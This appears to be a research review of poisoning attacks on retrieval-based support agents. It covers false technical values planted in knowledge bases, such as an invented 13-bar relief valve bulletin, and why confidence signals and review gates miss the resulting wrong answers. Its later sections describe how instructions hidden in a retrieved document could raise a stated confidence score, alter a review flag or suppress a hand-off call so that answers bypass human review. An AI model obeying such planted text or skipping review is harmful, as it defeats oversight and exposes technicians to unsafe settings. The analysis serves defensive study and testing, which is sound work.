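The graph attack targeted items that appear in several parts of the regulations, such as a component with its own rules in each part, using passages with competing claims about where a rule applies. Yingyan He had predicted that this would work better than the text attack, but it succeeded on only 22 of the 150 questions (15%). Seven of the 150 count as failures because no graph attack could be built for them.

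This does not show that a graph protects the system, because the graph attack made a different kind of claim and the difference between the two attacks was not statistically significant in the study's corrected test. The text attack also worked without the graph, cutting accuracy on targeted questions from 92% to 71% in a further test.

#### Invented amendments

In He's third attack, a planted notice of an invented 2026 amendment changed one value. The attack was tested on only three values: a shorter travel distance to an exit, a wider escape stair and a lower barrier at the edge of a roof. The system answered each question three times on the main knowledge base and three times on a larger one that included genuine amendments. All 18 answers repeated the invented value and the claim that the amendment had replaced the original rule.

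The strict rule counted none of the 18 answers as a successful attack, because they also contained the true value. One typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm as the 2019 figure, then said the 2026 amendment had raised it to 900 mm. The scoring marked many such answers as correct, but anyone who followed them would build to the invented figure.

Even without an attacker, the system sometimes presented a rule that had not yet come into force as current. It did this in one of five test questions on each of the two larger knowledge bases. Five questions are too few to estimate a rate, but the errors show that an invented amendment would exploit a weakness the system already has.

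### Why the rates are so far apart

PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate and the thesis's 22% come from the same basic attack, with five texts per question. The choice of model explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested nearly the same DeepSeek model as the thesis, and a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 35–49% of questions, compared with 11–16% of answers for a single passage in the thesis.

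Scoring explains part of the remaining difference. An answer that gives both the true and the false value counts as a successful attack under the PoisonedRAG rule but not under the strict one. The model in the original PoisonedRAG tests also received almost no genuine text, while LightRAG passed up to 20 chunks to the model and usually included genuine ones. The Approved Documents are public, so the model may also have learned some of their values in training. The thesis doesn't separate these effects.

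The lower rate suggests that a small, well-kept knowledge base gives a company with technical manuals real protection against bare assertions when the correct passage reliably reaches the model. Even so, the attacker's value replaced the correct one for about one question in five, and most of the questions concerned life safety. The three amendment cases suggest that the same knowledge base gives much less protection against a supposed update. They are too few to establish a rate, but the result is consistent with CorruptRAG's high success rates on much larger question sets.

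A company that tests its own support agent should therefore score each answer by the value it tells the reader to use. Checking whether the right or wrong number appears in the text can overstate the danger in one test and miss it in another.

### The four claims in the compressor case

The false bulletin gives 13 bar in every version of the compressor example. The versions differ in how they deal with the manual's figure of 10 bar.

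| Kind of claim | Treatment of the manual's 10 bar |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | No mention of it |
| Invented authority | No mention of it, but a testing body supposedly endorses 13 bar |
| Supposed update | The correct setting before a recent revision |
| Denial | A mistake in the manual |

If the model also receives the manual's paragraph, a bulletin that merely states a different figure contradicts it, and the agent may report both figures, as Copilot did with the two sales reports. A bulletin that claims to update the manual removes the contradiction. The agent can then treat the manual's figure as the old setting and the bulletin's as the new one, and cite both documents while recommending 13 bar.

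This version is also the hardest to reject by reading, because genuine service bulletins make the same kind of claim. A reader would need to know whether the engineering department issued the bulletin, which its text can't prove.

A denial of the correct answer is easier to question, because manufacturers seldom explain at length why their own manual is wrong. But a technician who sees only the agent's answer may never read the explanation in the knowledge base.

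### When a wrong value is dangerous

In the building standards study, Yingyan He calls a change "loosening" if the new value protects people less and "tightening" if it protects them more. Raising the relief valve setting from 10 bar to 13 is loosening. Lowering it to 7 bar would be tightening because the tank would be safer, even though the valve would vent too early and the compressor might not reach its working pressure.

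The model showed no sign of being more careful when a false value put people at risk. In a test of 127 pairs of attacks, one attack in each pair loosened a requirement and the other tightened the same one. Each kind succeeded 18.1% of the time. Only one attack worked in 20 of the pairs, the loosening one in ten and the tightening one in ten. The test could have missed a difference of up to about seven percentage points. The model's errors were, if anything, very slightly more common on life-safety questions.

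For some settings, an error in either direction can be dangerous. A bolt can work loose if it is tightened too little and snap if it is tightened too much. The size of the error also matters because equipment has safety margins. If the compressor's tank is rated for at most 11 bar, a false setting of 10.5 bar stays within the limit, but 13 bar exceeds it.

How soon someone would notice the error also matters. If a technician follows a false reset procedure and the controller doesn't restart, the mistake is obvious within minutes. A relief valve at the wrong setting shows no problem in normal use. The setting matters only when another part fails and the pressure keeps rising, which may be months after the technician asked the question. The answer's wording is unlikely to raise suspicion in the meantime, since the thesis found that wrong answers sounded about as certain as right ones.

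Companies may find it hard to agree on which values are the most dangerous. A blind second rating of the 150 building questions, on a three-point scale of safety consequences, matched the first on only 91. For equipment, the engineers who designed it are probably the best people to list these values, since they know its limits and what happens beyond them.

False guidance can also cause harm by omitting a safety step. A false procedure for replacing the relief valve might give every torque correctly but leave out the instruction to release the tank pressure first. The studies here measured wrong answers to factual questions, and Chang and colleagues note that they did not test open-ended ones. The published success rates therefore give little idea of how often a support agent would pass on a procedure with a missing safety step.

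## What false evidence does to the agent's confidence signals

Once the model has adopted the 13 bar figure, the review gate will hold the draft answer only if the answer's confidence score is low. Most methods of computing that score measure how well the answer fits the text the model received, and a false but coherent bulletin usually improves that fit.

### Calibration error and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

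ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 60 are correct. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is that bin's gap, |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. If the agent gives another 100 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and 60 of those are correct, the new bin has no gap and the overall ECE falls to 0.15.

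This averaging can hide the effect of a poisoned document, which usually affects only a few questions. If an agent gives 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and 900 are correct, its ECE is 0. If the false bulletin then turns nine correct answers about the relief valve into wrong ones, the ECE rises to just 0.009. An operator who watches the ECE for all traffic would see almost no change, even if every answer about that valve is now wrong.

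A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a random signal has an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get higher confidence scores than correct ones.

AUROC matters more than calibration for a review gate. If all the scores are too high by the same amount, the operator can raise the threshold to compensate. At an AUROC of about 0.5, a higher threshold sends more answers to reviewers but flags right and wrong ones at similar rates.

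### What each signal measures

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for a percentage or a rating out of five. Software can also look for hedging words such as "probably" in the answer. The bulletin is part of the input that shapes both the stated figure and the wording. If it gives 13 bar without qualification, it gives the model no reason to hedge.

**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Software can average these probabilities over an answer of T tokens:

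P_mean = (1/T) × Σ_t P(y_t | earlier tokens, X)

Here y_t is the token at position t, and X is the input, including the retrieved passages. A related measure, perplexity, is high when the model assigns the text low probability.

*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) tested how well perplexity detects answers that the retrieved passages don't support. On four open models, it compared faithful answers with answers of similar length that contained a small unsupported change, such as a different name or number. Perplexity separated the two with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91.

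That is a strong result, but the test counts an answer as good when the passages support it. If the retriever returns only the bulletin, 13 bar counts as good and 10 bar looks like an error.

Perplexity also worked badly when there was little evidence. With only one retrieved passage, the AUROC fell to 0.285 for one combination of model and question set and 0.200 for another, though the second figure rests on only seven supported answers. The models had sometimes filled gaps in the evidence with plausible answers from memory, which had low perplexity. A second passage brought the AUROC back to about 0.75. On an independent set of 875 human-labelled answers, the average AUROC was only 0.584.

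**Agreement between repeated samples.** The system can ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and check whether the answers agree. One such measure is semantic entropy, which Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, describe along with several others. It groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. A simple version counts the answers in each group:

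H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of answers in group i. If all ten samples give 13 bar, H is 0. If five give 13 bar and five give 10 bar, H is about 0.69. A gate that holds answers with H above 0.5 would deliver the unanimous wrong answer and hold the answer from the evenly split samples.

Ten samples from the same poisoned input aren't independent, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the bulletin is true. Checking for agreement can still help when the model also receives the manual's paragraph, because the contradiction may make the answers differ. If the bulletin presents 13 bar as an update, though, the answers may agree again.

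**Retrieval similarity.** Some systems treat a high similarity score between the question and the best passage as a sign that the knowledge base holds the answer. But the score reflects only that the two share a subject. In the earlier compressor example, the false bulletin scored higher than the manual's paragraph, so poisoning the knowledge base raised this confidence signal.

Ansari and Agrahari tested a related measure, the distance between the embeddings of the answer and the retrieved text. Its AUROC on the 875 human-labelled answers was 0.519, barely better than chance.

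A second model can read the answer and the passage it cites, then judge whether the passage supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves it open. This check, known as natural language inference or an entailment check, is useful against answers that the model has invented. But the false bulletin does support 13 bar, so an accurate checker will approve the answer.

In a thesis by He on the UK building standards, the checker's confidence had an AUROC of 0.21 on poisoned evidence, meaning that wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. The thesis attributes this reversal to the planted passages, which supported the wrong answers. When a filter removed passages from documents that were not on an approved list, the AUROC rose to 0.58.

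**Separately trained scorers.** A company can train another model to predict whether an answer is correct, using past answers that people or software have graded. These scorers differ in their inputs. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) takes the question and the answer as input but not the retrieved passages, so it can't detect that 13 bar came from an unusual bulletin or compare the figure with a manual.

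Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, describe a scorer used in customer support at the bank Capital One. Its input is the answering model's activations, the numbers computed inside the model as it processes the answer, so the retrieved passages affect that input. Experts graded the scorer's training answers on whether they were correct and grounded in the retrieved text. Huang and colleagues assume that the retrieved documents are correct, because legal and subject experts normally vet a bank's knowledge base. Poisoning makes that assumption false, and neither study tested its scorer on poisoned documents.

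The same assumption appears in theoretical work. Soudani and colleagues set out five rules that a good uncertainty measure should follow when a system adds documents to a question. Under one rule, uncertainty should fall if the answer changes after retrieval and the documents contradict the old answer and support the new one.

The rule is sensible when the documents are true, as Soudani and colleagues explicitly assume. But if the model would have answered 10 bar from memory and the false bulletin changes its answer to 13, a measure that followed the rule would show more confidence in the dangerous answer. Existing measures failed to satisfy all five rules even with trustworthy documents.

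The table gives the likely effect on each signal when the model adopts the false value.

| Signal | What it measures | Effect of a coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is | Little change, or higher confidence |
| Token probabilities | How predictable the answer is from the input and the model's memory | Higher confidence |
| Agreement between samples | Whether the same input keeps producing the same answer | More agreement, unless a true passage also reaches the model and splits the answers |
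| Retrieval similarity | Whether the question and passage share a subject | Higher similarity |
| Entailment check | Whether the cited passage supports the answer | Approval of the wrong answer |
| Trained scorer | How much the answer resembles past correct ones | Not tested; probably little protection for facts the scorer doesn't know |

### Performance on ordinary questions

Even without an attacker, these signals vary widely in quality. Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio on 32,419 graded answers from seven language models. On 1,953 answers to new questions, its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' stated confidence.

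They also simulated a company helpdesk where reviewers read the lowest-scoring answers first. The reviewers had to check 79% of answers to bring the system's accuracy to 95%, partly because the test questions were hard and only about 52% of the original answers were correct. Even a perfect scorer would have sent about 43% of answers to reviewers. A support agent that usually answers correctly would need much less review.

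In another version of the helpdesk test, the system sorted answers into three confidence levels and sent those in the top level automatically. The top level contained 34–43% of answers, depending on the model that wrote them, and 88–90% of these were correct. An error rate of about one in ten might be acceptable for questions about opening hours, but not for questions about relief valve settings.

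Pinocchio's scores also needed adjusting for models it had not seen in training. Its calibration error averaged 0.259 across four of these models. Adjusting the scores with 100 graded answers reduced the error to between 0.058 and 0.076, depending on the method. A company could do the same with its own support questions, but if all the graded answers came from a clean knowledge base, the adjustment would not account for poisoning.

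Capital One's scorer provides evidence from real customer support. Its knowledge base had about 8,500 documents, and the answering model was Llama 3.1 8B. When the system withheld 29.9% of answers, 95% of the rest were correct. This is useful for a busy support service, though outsiders can't examine the bank's data.

Simpler signals did much worse. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence in four small open models with ordinary retrieval. Every model had a calibration error above 0.4, averaged over four question sets. Token-level uncertainty can also be a weak signal. *INTRYGUE* (2026) scored supported and unsupported answers by the most uncertain token in each, and the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

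Hedging words are a particularly poor confidence signal. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) used wording signals to predict which answers needed escalation and got an AUROC of 0.483, about the same as guessing. Escalation there meant sending the question to a more expensive retrieval system, so the result is only indirect evidence about when to call a person. Adding words such as "maybe" to the answers, or removing them, changed Pinocchio's AUROC by less than 0.02, so it also relied little on hedging.

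Lathkar also found that incomplete evidence can make a model's confidence more misleading. The main test used 160 questions that each required three linked facts. Even when the model was given none of these facts, its more confident answers tended to need better retrieval, and high confidence predicted this need with an AUROC of 0.613. Supplying one fact raised the AUROC to 0.656. It fell to 0.595 with two facts and to 0.536, close to chance, with all three.

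The increase after one fact is small, and Llama 3.1 8B did not show it. If the effect is real, though, it could matter for technical support, where a retrieved chunk may identify the right valve without giving its setting. The model would then have to guess the setting but would know enough to sound informed.

### Performance on false evidence

#### Token probabilities and repeated samples

*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For each question, the model received either five genuine passages or three genuine ones and two from the PoisonedRAG attack. The researchers ran each version ten times.

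With poisoned passages, the average token probability was higher and varied less from one question to the next. The ten answers to each question were also more alike. A gate based on token probabilities or sample agreement would therefore have been less likely to hold the poisoned answers. (Ren and colleagues went on to build a detector that looks at the model's attention to each document instead.)

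Some of the extra confidence may have come from how directly the poisoned PoisonedRAG passages state an answer. A model reading the genuine passages had to combine facts from different articles. A short true passage that stated the answer might also have raised the probabilities. That would not make the signal any safer, since a false service bulletin can be just as direct.

#### Stated confidence

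Liu and colleagues tested how contradictory passages affect two small open models. They first gave each model a passage supporting the correct answer, then added two passages supporting a wrong one. Accuracy fell but stated confidence stayed about the same, so the calibration error rose sharply. When the two extra passages were merely unhelpful, stated confidence increased.

The researchers then trained models to judge the retrieved passages before stating a confidence level, and to fall back on their own knowledge when the passages contradict each other. Calibration improved on both familiar and new question sets. But a model has little knowledge to fall back on for details such as the valve setting of a particular compressor.

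*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) examined how assertively models word their wrong answers. It used 100 questions about common misconceptions, with three passages per question. Each answer was scored by hand as 0 (hedged), 1 (neutral) or 2 (assertive). The table shows how much more assertive the wrong answers were with false passages than with clean ones.

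| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | +1.165 | +0.873 |
| All three | +1.607 | +1.591 |

Because the scale stops at 2, increases this large imply that wrong answers with clean passages averaged no more than about 0.4, so most of them must have been hedged. False passages seem to have replaced hedged mistakes with assertive ones. A gate that looks for hedging might catch the hedged mistakes but would miss the assertive ones.

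These results come from small samples. For GPT-4o, the comparison with three false passages covers about 28 wrong answers in the clean condition and 42 in the poisoned one. Both models are also old by current standards, and human ratings of tone are partly subjective.

The building standards thesis by He provides a larger test on technical documents. The model answered 150 questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, first with the clean knowledge base and then with one that contained five false passages for each of 75 targeted questions.

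| Measure | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated 5 | 95% | 75% |
| Accuracy of answers rated 5 | 91.4% | 61.6% |
| Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.309 |
| AUROC | 0.650 | 0.489 |

The ratings dropped somewhat, mainly from 5 to 4, but with an AUROC of 0.489 they no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. A gate that delivered only answers rated 5 would have let through about 35 wrong answers from the clean knowledge base and 124 from the poisoned one. Because half the questions were not targets, the figures probably understate how unreliable the ratings were for targeted questions.

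The wording of the answers gave little more warning. Accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Hedging words stayed at about one per thousand.

#### Confidence thresholds

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about thresholds. It tests four decision models, which choose an action and return a probability for each option without writing out any reasoning. Two are versions of Jev, a model trained specifically to make its probabilities accurate.

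Each of the 1,440 tasks showed a simulated web page with numbers, a comment and a set of buttons. The model had to compare the numbers or do a calculation, then click the right answer. In the poisoned versions, the comment stated a false result or a false interpretation of the numbers, while the true numbers stayed on the page.

The four models' average calibration error rose from 2.6% on clean pages to 36.7% with false results and 36.1% with false interpretations. A company that tested one of these models on clean pages would have had good reason to trust its probabilities, but would have learned almost nothing about how reliable they were on poisoned pages.

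The averages hide large differences between models and between types of false evidence. Jev 1.14 had a calibration error of only 6.9% with false results but 52.8% with false interpretations. Luna Decisions, a model from OpenAI, became much less confident when it saw false interpretations. Only 16% of the errors these interpretations introduced had a confidence of 0.8 or more, compared with 67% for Jev 1.13.

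The next table shows what two thresholds would do with Jev 1.13. The last column is the gate's miss rate, calculated from the model's accuracy in each condition.

| Page | Threshold | Decisions delivered | Wrong decisions delivered | Share of all wrong decisions delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 1,251 | 9 | 12% |
| Clean | 0.95 | 1,091 | 2 | 3% |
| False result | 0.8 | 924 | 696 | 76% |
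| False result | 0.95 | 484 | 464 | 51% |
| False interpretation | 0.8 | 700 | 586 | 64% |
| False interpretation | 0.95 | 350 | 317 | 35% |

On clean pages, a threshold of 0.8 holds back 88% of the model's mistakes and delivers fewer than 1% wrong decisions. With false results on the page, the same threshold lets through 76% of the mistakes.

When the agent receives false results, raising the threshold to 0.95 reduces the wrong decisions it delivers from 696 to 464. But it also reduces the correct ones from 228 to 20, so the share of delivered decisions that are wrong rises from 75% to 96%.

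The poisoned comments lowered the probability of the correct action in 87–99% of cases where a model had answered correctly without them, often without changing the decision. But an operator can detect this drop only by comparing the poisoned page with a clean version, which a working system would not normally have.

#### Brief reasoning

Li and colleagues also tested whether a little reasoning would help. They compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, an ordinary chat version of the same base model, on 48 tasks with two poisoned pages each. They instructed all versions to weigh the comment carefully against the original numbers.

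| Version | Accuracy on poisoned pages | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 38.5% | 0.29 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68.8% | 1.19 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning effort | 95.8% | 1.94 seconds |

The reasoning averaged fewer than 30 tokens, about one sentence. Switching to the chat version accounted for some of the improvement, and brief reasoning added another 27 percentage points. Reasoning this short takes little time, and a technician using a support agent can easily wait two seconds.

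Reasoning may help less with a false bulletin. These tasks always included the correct numbers, so the model could find the answer by doing the arithmetic. Reasoning could similarly help a support agent notice that the manual and the bulletin conflict, or that 13 bar exceeds a tank limit given in another passage. But if the agent receives only the bulletin, it has nothing to check 13 bar against. The reasoning test also measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether confidence became more reliable on the answers that stayed wrong.

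A different instruction, to ignore all outside information, restored most of Jev 1.13's calibration. With false results on the page, its error fell from 47.2% to 3.7%. This confirms that the comment was causing the problem, but a support agent can't do its job without using its documents.

### Missed flags without an injected instruction

In these tests, false content in the poisoned passages was enough to keep the model's confidence high on many wrong answers, even without instructions to report high confidence. A flag triggered by low confidence would have missed those answers. An attacker can also embed instructions that target the stated confidence directly, but removing them all from the knowledge base would not stop false content from keeping confidence high.

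The compressor example gives an idea of the size of the effect. With the same invented rates as before for retrieval (0.9) and belief (0.5), and Jev 1.13's miss rate on clean pages, the company will expect:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.054

That is about five unreviewed wrong answers for every 100 technicians who ask. With the miss rate that Li and colleagues' results imply for false results, the figure becomes:

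0.9 × 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.342

Now about 34 technicians get the wrong setting with no human check, because the company measured its gate only on ordinary mistakes.

The size of this effect in a real support agent is still unknown. The miss rates come from simulated browser decisions, which usually involved a calculation and had only two to four options. Most of the RAG studies used small or older models and general-knowledge questions. The thesis by He used realistic technical documents and a recent model, but tested only one system. None of these studies ran a complete support agent, with company manuals and a working review gate, on a poisoned knowledge base.

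The signals still helped in some cases. Luna Decisions' confidence fell when it received false interpretations, and a true passage can make repeated answers disagree. An operator can measure how often the signals help by planting harmless false values in a private copy of the knowledge base and counting how many of the resulting wrong answers the gate delivers.

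## How instructions hidden in a document can suppress the flag

False content can keep the model's confidence high, but an instruction embedded in a document can direct the model not to flag its answer for review. If the model's output changes as directed, an answer it would have marked as doubtful can go straight to the technician.

### Why a model may obey a document

The model receives its instructions, the question and the retrieved chunks as one run of text. Headings or special markers usually separate the parts, but these are tokens like the rest. The model has learned from examples to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing enforces that ranking in unfamiliar cases.

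*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the model may read retrieved documents as trusted context. A support agent's system prompt usually encourages this by telling it to rely on the company's documents. Those documents are also full of genuine instructions. A manual may tell the reader to release the tank pressure before removing a valve, or say that a certain repair needs no supervisor. The model can't ignore every command it retrieves, so it has to distinguish instructions meant for the technician from attempts to control its own behaviour.

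Agents that search several times before answering have more chances to pick up hidden instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that each retrieval step can bring in injected text, which may change the agent's plan or make it call tools it shouldn't. Suppressing a flag can be even easier, since the agent may only have to skip a tool call.

### Three ways to affect review

Many agents ask the model to state a confidence score with its answer. Suppose the model receives both the manual and the false bulletin. Because they disagree, it would normally report 0.6, and a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would hold the answer. If an injected instruction raises the score to 0.9, the gate delivers the answer, even if the wording is as hesitant as before. Code that compares the wording with the score might detect the mismatch.

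Some agents return structured output, a fixed set of fields that ordinary code can read, and one field may state whether the answer needs review. The software can force the model to enter true or false there, but this doesn't ensure that the value is correct. If the software allows the field to be missing and treats a missing value as "no review needed", the injection only has to make the model leave it out. If the software uses a topic or risk level field to decide which answers need review, an injection could make the model label a relief valve question as routine.

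In other designs, the model calls a hand-off tool to pass a case to a person. An injection succeeds if it stops the model from making that call. The log then looks the same as for an ordinary answer, so an operator could notice the problem only by tracking how often the agent hands over cases on each subject.

The table shows which gate designs an injection can affect in each of these ways.

| Gate design | Altered confidence score | Altered flag field | Missing hand-off call |
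|---|---|---|---|
| Code compares the model's stated confidence with a threshold | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Code reads a flag field that the model fills in | Not exposed | Exposed | Not exposed |
| The model decides whether to call the hand-off tool | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Code holds the answer if any of the three asks for review | Exposed only if the other two also fail | Exposed only if the other two also fail | Exposed only if the other two also fail |
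| Code decides from the technician's question alone | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

The gate that combines all three signals is less of an improvement than it looks, because one model produces all three after reading the same text. An injection that changes one signal may well change the others.

Token probabilities and agreement between samples are harder to target because the model doesn't write those numbers itself. An injection can still affect them by changing the answer, and it is present each time the system repeats the question.

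An injection can also affect answers that have nothing to do with the false value. If the bulletin's chunk is among the five retrieved for a question about tank inspections, the agent may stop flagging its ordinary mistakes there too. This makes the attack more harmful but easier to spot, since the share of flagged answers would fall across a group of questions.

### The MITRE ATLAS definitions

The American research non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *RAG Poisoning* describes an attacker putting malicious content into data that a RAG system indexes, so that the content contaminates later conversations through the search results. The content may include false or misleading information, prompt injections or false RAG entries. A bulletin that gives the false value of 13 bar and tries to suppress the flag is therefore a single case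 of RAG Poisoning. A security team that records incidents by ATLAS technique should also record which kinds of content it found, because a scanner that catches the injection may miss the false value.

One of these kinds of content has its own entry in MITRE ATLAS, called *False RAG Entry Injection*. It is text inside an ordinary document that the model mistakes for a separate retrieved document. This can work because the boundaries between chunks are also text. One bulletin could look to the model like two documents that agree on 13 bar, and MITRE notes that the attacker may be able to invent the second document's title, author and date. The apparent agreement could raise the model's confidence even if the bulletin contains no instruction about confidence. The operator can't delete the invented document directly, because the index has no record of it, and has to find the real document that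 contains it.

### Research on similar attacks

#### Attacks on stated confidence

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests whether small changes to a model's input can alter its stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu changed the user's question, the system prompt or a worked example, using synonyms, typos and other word changes. They also searched for short strings of words that would lower confidence when added to many different prompts. Most tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, on general, medical and legal questions.

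The attacks cut average confidence by up to 30%, though most had a much smaller effect. Replacing words in the question with synonyms lowered confidence by an average of 5.8 percentage points. The changes often altered the answer too, and most of the defences the researchers tried didn't help or made matters worse.

These results show that a model's stated confidence can change even when the meaning of the question barely does. But every attack was designed to lower confidence, which would send more answers to reviewers. An attacker could use that to overload the reviewers, but not to get the 13 bar answer past them. The study included no retrieved documents and doesn't show that raising confidence is equally easy. GPT-3.5 usually stated a confidence above 90% before any attack, so there was often little room to raise it.

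#### Misleading confidence cues

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, came closer to the support agent case by using RAG systems. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by how many options the system couldn't rule out. One of their two methods keeps every option c for which

1 − p_c ≤ q

where p_c is the probability the model gives to option c. The researchers set the cut-off q on other questions so that the remaining options include the right answer a chosen share of the time. Suppose q is 0.6 and the model gives 13 bar a probability of 0.5, 10 bar 0.42 and 8 bar 0.08. The system keeps 13 and 10, because 0.5 and 0.58 are below the cut-off, and drops 8. A gate could hold any answer for which more than one option remains.

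In one test, the researchers showed the model its own confidence scores from an earlier attempt but swapped the highest score with a lower one. They left the retrieved documents unchanged. Most of the RAG methods then became less accurate and more uncertain. An attacker would cause more wrong answers this way, but a gate based on this uncertainty measure would also be more likely to hold them.

One method, REPLUG, was largely unaffected. It has the model process each document separately and then combines the probabilities.

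The misleading scores supported an option the model had been unlikely to choose, which may be why uncertainty rose. An injection in the false bulletin would more likely support an answer the bulletin had already made plausible. A second version of the experiment, which showed the model its true scores, is closer to that case, but the paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether uncertainty mostly rose or fell. Neither version measured stated confidence, and both put the scores in the prompt rather than in a retrieved document.

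#### Poisoning combined with injection

*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. The attacker plants five passages that support a wrong answer to one chosen question, and also adds text to whatever the user asks. The added text pulls those passages into the search results and directs the model to answer the chosen question instead. To add this text, the attacker must control something between the user and the model, such as a browser plugin or a server that forwards requests.

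On Natural Questions, the combined attack succeeded 96–100% of the time across eight models. Its success rate was 4 to 16 percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's on seven of them and the same on the eighth. The gains were 5 to 12 points on MS-MARCO and 0 to 7 on HotpotQA, where PoisonedRAG already succeeded at least 90% of the time. An attack that only added text to the question, with no poisoned passages, never succeeded on Natural Questions or MS-MARCO.

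This may not show that injection needs false evidence to work, because an attack counted as successful only if the response contained one exact wrong answer, which a model was unlikely to produce without the poisoned passages. Wang and colleagues do, however, say that models often ignore injected instructions when the retrieved passages are genuine. The combined attack also used only one target question for each question set, so its near-perfect scores may not apply to other targets.

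The compressor case also differs from this attack because someone who only uploads a bulletin can't change the technician's question, and a technician who asks about a relief valve would notice an answer to something else. Wang and colleagues didn't measure confidence or include a review gate. Their results show that an instruction and false evidence can reinforce each other in changing an answer, but not whether they do the same in suppressing a flag.

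### How often current models obey injected text

In the eight-model comparison by Zhurekbay and colleagues, a direct instruction in a retrieved passage succeeded 37% to 94% of the time. AI companies report much lower rates for some of their latest products. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) says that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 working as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, or 0.5% with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external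 benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

Progress hasn't been steady, though. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows similar declines in safety. The companies' figures are also hard to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card covers only attacks already known to OpenAI that came through connectors, which link the model to other services.

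A company's support agent may be less safe than the best of these results suggest. The gap between 31.5% and 0.5% came from safeguards around the model, which a company that builds its own agent may not have. Many companies also use cheaper models for routine support.

Browser tests usually check whether an attacker can make an agent do something clearly unauthorised. An instruction to change a confidence score may look more like an ordinary formatting rule, so a safeguard trained on harmful actions could miss it, and none of these figures measure whether that happens.

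A poisoned document also gets a new chance each time the retriever returns it. If a model obeys with probability r on each question, the chance that it obeys at least once in n questions is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

If a hidden instruction has a 0.5% chance of suppressing the flag on each question, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 200 questions is about 63%. The real figure could be lower, because the same text may keep failing for the same reason. But even a low rate can matter for a busy agent that gives safety instructions.

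### Injections found in real use

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had used about 50 different prompts to try to influence AI assistants for promotion. Its researchers found the prompts over 60 days while examining links in email traffic. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor.

Most of the prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which contained both the summary request and an instruction to remember the company as a trustworthy source. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including ready-made code for adding the buttons to a website.

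These cases show that ordinary businesses, not just criminals, will try to change which sources an AI system trusts. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust comments that strangers post there. A support agent that remembers instructions between conversations could have a similar problem.

But the prompts reached the assistants through links that users clicked, and they targeted the assistants' memory rather than a company knowledge base. Microsoft lists hidden text in documents as another possible route. The report also counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

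### No test found of the full attack

A limited search of research papers and the web found no test in which one poisoned document both gave a support agent a false technical value and tried to suppress its review flag. The search didn't cover news reports, so it can't rule out a real incident.

Existing tests leave out important parts of the attack. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested five models as customer service agents, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the malicious instructions came from the customer. The agents had no documents to retrieve and no tools to call. LatticeFlow's published evaluation for knowledge base poisoning includes a sample billing article with a hidden command. The command is meant to change the agent's role and make it offer a discount, but it doesn't mention review.

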